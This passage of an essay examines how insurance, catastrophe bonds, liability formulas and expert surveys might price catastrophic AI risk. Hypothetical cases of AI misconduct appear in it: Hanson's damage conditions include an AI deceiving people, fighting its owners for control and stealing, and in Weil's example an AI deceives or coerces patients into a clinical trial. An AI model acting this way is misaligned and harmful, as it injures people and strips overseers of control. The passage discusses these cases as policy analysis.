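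New kinds of bonds can also have trouble attracting investors. The Geneva Association interviewed people from about 25 organizations in the market and found that some funds lacked permission from their own investors to buy cyber risk, while others disliked the varied wording of cyber policies or worried that they couldn't resell the bonds. Perhaps 10 to 15 investors took part in the early cyber deals, compared with as many as 30 to 40 for a natural-disaster bond. Insurance Insider ILS reported that Beazley's early bond raised less than some had hoped, partly because it covered such a broad range of events.

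Investor demand can also grow when the danger has not shrunk. Investors bought more than $5 billion of bonds with some wildfire risk in 2025, over twice the 2024 figure, although a few years earlier they had considered the risk too hard to model (Claims Journal's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose 'Once Untouchable' Status* (2025)). Wildfires had not become less dangerous over those years. Similarly, the pandemic bonds attracted far more buyers than the World Bank needed, less than three years before Covid-19.

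Sometimes bonds are absent because sponsors choose not to issue them. By early September 2026, no insurer had issued a cyber bond in the standard tradable format that year. In *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, Evans (2026) attributes this to conditions in the wider insurance market. AI developers might likewise issue no bonds because they prefer to keep the risk.

A failed sale would therefore be weak evidence. Suppose investors would reject the first AI bond 80% of the time if the risk was high and 60% of the time if it was low. After a rejection, someone who started at even odds would be only 57% sure that the risk was high. The evidence would be stronger if the same funds had just bought cyber bonds with similar wording but refused the AI bond at twice the spread.

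### The top of a liability tower

PG&E's bond was part of $1.4 billion of liability cover for wildfires. A company that needs this much cover usually buys it from many insurers, in a stack of layers called a tower. A frontier developer that wanted several hundred million dollars of cover would probably do the same, and the price of the top layers seems the natural place to look for an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

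Minimum prices make it harder to infer risk from premiums, as they did in the upper reactor layers. If the minimum is $5,000 per million dollars of cover, or 0.5%, and 30% of that goes to expenses, the price is consistent with any expected loss from zero to 0.35% of the cover. A developer with a 0.01% chance of using up the layer would pay the same as one with a 0.3% chance.

The number of insurers in a tower can also be misleading, because most may be followers, which each take a share on much the same terms as the lead insurer without making their own estimate. They judge only that the price is high enough, which is much easier than working out what it should be. Their refusals may be more informative, particularly if a follower with experience of AI turns down a price that the lead accepted.

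When few insurers are willing to take part, the most reluctant one can set the price. Suppose four insurers will each cover $25 million of a $100 million layer, at minimum rates of 3%, 4%, 5% and 9% of the limit. If all of them receive the same rate, the customer has to pay 9% to fill the layer. If a fifth insurer offers to cover $25 million at 5%, the price falls to 5%. The implied risk falls by nearly half, even though the original four insurers haven't changed their views.

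Bond investors have more influence on the price of each layer, because the sponsor adjusts the spread according to how much they want to buy. But they often depend on the same few modeling firms. Buyers of Beazley's first tradable cyber bond received results from two firms, which the Geneva Association says is rare for property bonds.

### Comparing layers and firms

Differences between prices can be informative even when the prices themselves are not. Beazley's December 2025 bond had three parts, each covering a share of a different layer of Beazley's losses from a single cyber event, according to Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*.

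| Layer of Beazley's losses | Modeled expected loss | Spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 to $600 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| $600 million to $1 billion | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| $1 to $1.4 billion | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |

One way to estimate expected losses from the spreads alone is to divide them by 2.44, the average ratio of spread to expected loss for all catastrophe bonds at the time. For the top layer this gives 2.9%, about three and a half times the modeled figure. Dividing the difference between two spreads can be more accurate. The bottom layer's spread was 3.5 percentage points higher than the top layer's, which gives a difference in expected loss of 1.4 points, close to the modeled 1.2. Much of each spread seems to be a fixed charge that has little to do with the layer's expected loss, and subtracting one spread from the other removes it. The method is less accurate for neighboring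 layers, giving a difference of 0.8 points between the top two, compared with 0.5 in the model.

Subtracting one layer's price from another's works only because investors priced each layer separately. While Beazley was marketing the bond, the spread on the bottom layer fell below the range first offered, but the spread on the middle layer stayed within its range. In a liability tower where each layer costs a fixed share of the one beneath, the difference would only reflect the insurers' pricing rule, and if two layers were both at the minimum price, it would be zero.

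Comparing the prices of different developers' bonds would also remove the fixed charge, along with much of the extra spread for losses that coincide with a fall in AI shares. The bonds would need the same trigger, size and maturity, and investors would have to price them separately. If one developer released a new model and its bond then fell by $3 while its rivals' bonds barely moved, investors would probably have become more worried about that developer in particular. With only 10 or 15 investors trading, though, a single fund selling to raise cash could cause the same fall.

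## Charging for harms that no policy would pay

Investors in a catastrophe bond can lose only their collateral, and a liability insurer pays only what its policy promises. Harm beyond those limits doesn't affect the price, even if the people setting the price understand the danger perfectly.

Some harms are too large to insure. Trout estimates that the most liability cover any company can assemble across all its policies is about $20 billion. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says policies tend to top out around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, $10 billion would pay for 1,000 deaths.

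Insurers also exclude some events altogether. Trout thinks it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and some now exclude AI too. Other harms are spread so thinly that nobody can sue. After the worst catastrophes, there might be no courts to award damages or insurers to pay them.

### A flat premium and a growing risk

Suppose a developer has a $500 million policy, and its models become more dangerous over two years. All the numbers in the table are invented.

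| Harm | This year | Two years later | Insurer's expected payout in either year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | 2% chance of $200 million | The same | $4 million |
| Accident far above the limit | 0.2% chance of $5 billion | 0.2% chance of $50 billion | $1 million |
| Collapse of the power grid, which the policy excludes | 0.01% chance of $1 trillion | 0.05% chance of $1 trillion | $0 |
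| Damage spread too thinly for anyone to sue | $100 million | $500 million | $0 |
| Catastrophe that kills 100 million people and leaves no working courts | 1 in 1 million chance of $1,000 trillion | 1 in 100,000 chance of $1,000 trillion | $0 |

The expected harm rises from $1.2 billion a year to $11.1 billion, but the insurer still expects to pay $5 million. If it holds $500 million of capital at an extra return of 2% and spends 30% of the premium on expenses, it charges $21.4 million in both years. If the developer also made ordinary accidents half as likely, the premium would fall to $18.6 million. These premiums are correct for the insurer because they are based only on what it promised to pay.

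Higher limits and fewer exclusions would make premiums reflect some of the missing harm, but not the harm in the last row of the table. A government can make developers pay for that harm only by charging them before the catastrophe happens.

### Hanson's multiplier

The economist Robin Hanson would charge for harms that no policy would pay by making smaller accidents very expensive if they resemble a catastrophe. *Foom Liability* (Hanson, 2023) considers a scenario nicknamed "foom", in which an AI improves itself so fast that its owners lose control and it kills everyone. Hanson argues that so many things have to go wrong for this to happen that there should be many more near misses, in which only some of them do.

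Hanson would hold developers liable for such accidents even if they had been careful, and set the damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose M, a fixed sum, and F, a multiplier above one. N is the number of these eight conditions that helped cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
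- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from others

With M at $10 million, H at $50 million and F at 3, a developer owes $60 million if none of the conditions contributed. It owes $540 million if two did, $4.86 billion if four did and $394 billion if all eight did.

M makes near misses expensive even when they do little damage. If an AI broke into another company's systems and cost the victim $2 million, the developer would owe $108 million if two of the conditions applied and $972 million if four did. In the AXRP interview, Weil objects that many of the conditions aren't yes-or-no matters and that giving them equal weight seems arbitrary. Lawyers would have a lot to dispute, and each disputed condition would change the bill by a factor of three.

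Hanson would require developers to insure against these damages. Suppose an insurer estimates a 1% annual chance of the $50 million accident with four conditions. Its expected annual payout would be $48.6 million, compared with $500,000 if the developer owed only for the harm. Outsiders know the formula, so they could work back from the premium to the 1% after allowing for the insurer's loading.

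That 1% would be an estimate of the chance of the near miss, not of the catastrophe. Hanson deliberately left the chance of a catastrophe out of the formula because he wanted a policy that would work reasonably well whether the danger was large or small. If lawmakers doubled F, the expected payout would rise 16-fold without any change in the risk. The closest near misses would also be uninsurable, since with six conditions the damages in the example reach $43.7 billion.

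### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes basing punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, on the risk of catastrophe. In his example, an AI running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The developer would compensate them and also pay for the chance, estimated as of deployment, that the AI's behavior would cause a catastrophe.

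Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share. With U for the expected uninsurable harm, which Weil calls N, it is

S = U × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

CP is the victim's own compensation and CT is the total for all victims. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

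Suppose the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, U is $1 billion. If the victims' injuries total $100 million, a patient with $2 million of injuries receives $20 million in punitive damages. If her kind of injury is only half as closely linked to the catastrophic risk as the average, she receives $10 million.

The amount a developer expects to pay depends heavily on how courts calculate CT. Weil defines it as the harm expected beforehand, but suggests that courts could add up the harm that occurred. Suppose the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong. If courts use the actual $100 million, the punitive damages total $1 billion, but the developer has only a 10% chance of paying them, so it expects to pay $100 million for a risk worth $1 billion. If courts use the expected $10 million, the total is $10 billion and the developer expects to pay the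 full $1 billion. But $10 billion is already about the most Weil thinks insurers will cover.

Punitive damages quickly become uninsurable themselves if the catastrophe is bad enough. In the interview, Weil adds a one in a million chance of human extinction to his example. At $10 million per life for eight billion people, that adds $80 billion to U, without counting future generations.

Juries would estimate U after hearing experts for both sides, who might rely on tests of what the model can do and what it tends to do. Weil thinks juries' estimates can be imprecise as long as they aren't biased, because developers will respond to the damages they expect on average. But an insurer would base its premium on the risk it expected juries to find, even if its own estimate was different. If it believed the risk was 1 in 10,000 but expected juries to settle on 1 in a million, it would charge for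 1 in a million.

Weil's plan could produce more informative prices because it would start with a low threshold for what counts as uninsurable and let developers raise it by proving they can buy more cover. A developer that found a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms above that amount. This would give developers a reason to ask insurers about layers of cover that nobody prices today.

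### Catastrophes without near misses

Hanson and Weil both assume that small accidents and catastrophes have the same causes, which is untested because there has been no AI catastrophe. Weil admits in the interview that some kinds of catastrophe may have no near misses. He also accepts in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that companies might eliminate the warning accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. His remedy is to give heavy weight to EP, but he says EP is hard to estimate.

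If the link between near misses and catastrophes broke, premiums would fall when they should rise. Suppose this year's model has a 5% chance of a near miss and a 0.05% chance of a catastrophe. Next year's model is better at hiding its plans until nobody can stop it, so the chance of a near miss drops to 0.5% while the chance of a catastrophe stays the same. The insurer's expected payout falls by 90%. An outsider who still assumed 100 near misses for every catastrophe would estimate the catastrophic risk at 0.005%, a tenth of the true figure.

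Trout's mandate for insurable catastrophes depends on a similar assumption. He expects it to reduce extinction risk too, but only to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

### Insurers who may not pay

Many American states restrict insurance for punitive damages, on the theory that a punishment loses its point if an insurer pays it. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, is one of them. Hanson also calls his extra damages punitive, so the same rules could apply to his plan.

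Either plan could still work as a deterrent under such a restriction, since the developer would have to pay the punitive damages itself. But the liability premium would cover only compensation, so no outsider would estimate how likely punitive damages were. Weil's plan would also lose the caution he relies on insurers to supply when a developer's leaders don't believe in the danger.

Lawmakers could make an exception for AI. They would have a fair argument, because the restrictions are aimed at malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil wants punitive damages even for conduct that is neither. But current law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. In the clinical trial example, they are 10 or 100 times the compensation, depending on how courts calculate CT. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to change these rules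 and that legislation is a better hope.

Trout also expects courts' estimates to vary widely, and he thinks the damages would be such an indirect signal that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

### A fee set by experts

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging developers before any accident happens. The government would promise to cover uninsurable disasters, and developers would have to pay a fee for each training run that used more than a certain amount of computing power. Reactor owners once paid the government a similar fee based only on a reactor's power, whereas Trout's fee would also depend on the risk.

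A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts would supply the probabilities. If the experts put the chance of a training run causing a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $10 million.

The fee for extinction risk could vary enormously, depending on the probability experts assign to it. Trout's 2025 article cites AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from AI within three decades. If the chance is 10%, spread evenly over those decades, and each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, developers would together owe about $267 trillion a year, more than twice the world's annual output. If the experts instead put the risk at one in a billion a year, developers would owe $80 million a year.

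The government couldn't pay claims after an extinction either. Trout accepts this and says his program can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm its activity is expected to do to others. Weil doubts that a tax would work for AI, because nobody can measure a system's risk in advance. Trout proposes getting the estimate from the people who know most, including the developers who pay the fee, and rewarding them for honesty.

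### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The method he chose, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, can score answers that nobody can check. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that each respondent states what they believe and predicts how everyone else will answer.

An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. A second score rewards accurate predictions, so respondents have a reason to take both questions seriously.

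Suppose 100 experts say whether the risk of some disaster is high or low. Those who privately think it is high expect 35% of the group to answer "high", and those who think it is low expect 20% to do so. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so they expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common that opinion is. Each expert therefore expects an honest answer to score higher. The table shows the score each expert expects if the shares turn out as she predicts.

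| Expert's real view | Expected score for answering "high" | Expected score for answering "low" |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | +0.36 | −0.13 |
| The risk is low | −0.11 | +0.04 |

If 40 experts then answer "high" and 60 answer "low", the average prediction for "high" is 25%. "High" is more common than predicted, so it scores +0.47, while "low" scores −0.20.

The method assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs and differ only in their private evidence. It also requires enough respondents, each of whom must expect most of the others to be honest. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the number needed depends on beliefs the surveyor doesn't know, and that with only three respondents, honesty may not be the best strategy.

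Honest answers also earn less if people already know how the group will answer. If everyone correctly predicted that 40% would say "high", both answers would score zero. Trout would therefore forbid participants to run their own surveys of experts shortly beforehand. But AI researchers discuss their estimates in public all the time, and publishing the results of one survey would weaken the incentive for honesty in the next. The reward also shrinks when people give the same answer for different reasons. Here, one expert might fear terrorists and another an AI that escapes control.

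### Collusion

Developers have a reason to lie, since lower answers would reduce their fees. Trout would offer large rewards for honesty, or leave out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. He would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers.

Leaving out a developer's own answer stops it from lowering its fee alone, but developers could still agree to lower one another's fees. Suppose 20 of the 40 experts who think the risk is high have ties to developers, and they agree to answer "low" without changing their predictions. The share answering "high" falls to 20%. "High" now scores −0.22 and "low" scores +0.08, so the 20 who stayed honest score lower than the colluders. Any one colluder who switched back to "high" would also score lower, which helps hold the group together. The colluders would each have scored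 +0.47 if they had all answered honestly, so the scheme benefits only people who gain something else from a low estimate, as developers do.

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studies collusion in a related method that compares respondents' answers with one another. In its example with 100 respondents, a group needs about 28 members to score higher by agreeing on an answer than by answering honestly. Those respondents care only about their scores, but developers would also save on fees, so a smaller group might be enough.

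### An estimate without a market

Trout calls his program market-based because private experts would compete to give the best-informed estimates, but the term fits only loosely. Developers couldn't refuse the fee or find a cheaper seller, and no expert would lose money if the disaster happened. Each expert's reward would depend on what the other experts said, so a mistake they all shared wouldn't lower anyone's reward. Lawyers and underwriters surveyed in 1960 would probably have seen little risk of mass asbestos lawsuits, and this scoring would not have corrected them.

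Only one part of the program would let developers choose where their own money goes. Trout would use some of the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research, with much larger matches for projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no match. Developers' choices might show which dangers they took most seriously, but not how likely they thought those dangers were.

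The survey could still provide a useful second estimate for the harms that premiums leave out. Developers could report what they conclude from their private evidence without revealing it, which might avoid the secrecy problem that insurers and auditors face. But the fee gives developers a reason to lie, which makes the survey less trustworthy. A government that only wanted the estimate could run the survey without a fee, though developers would then pay nothing for the risk.
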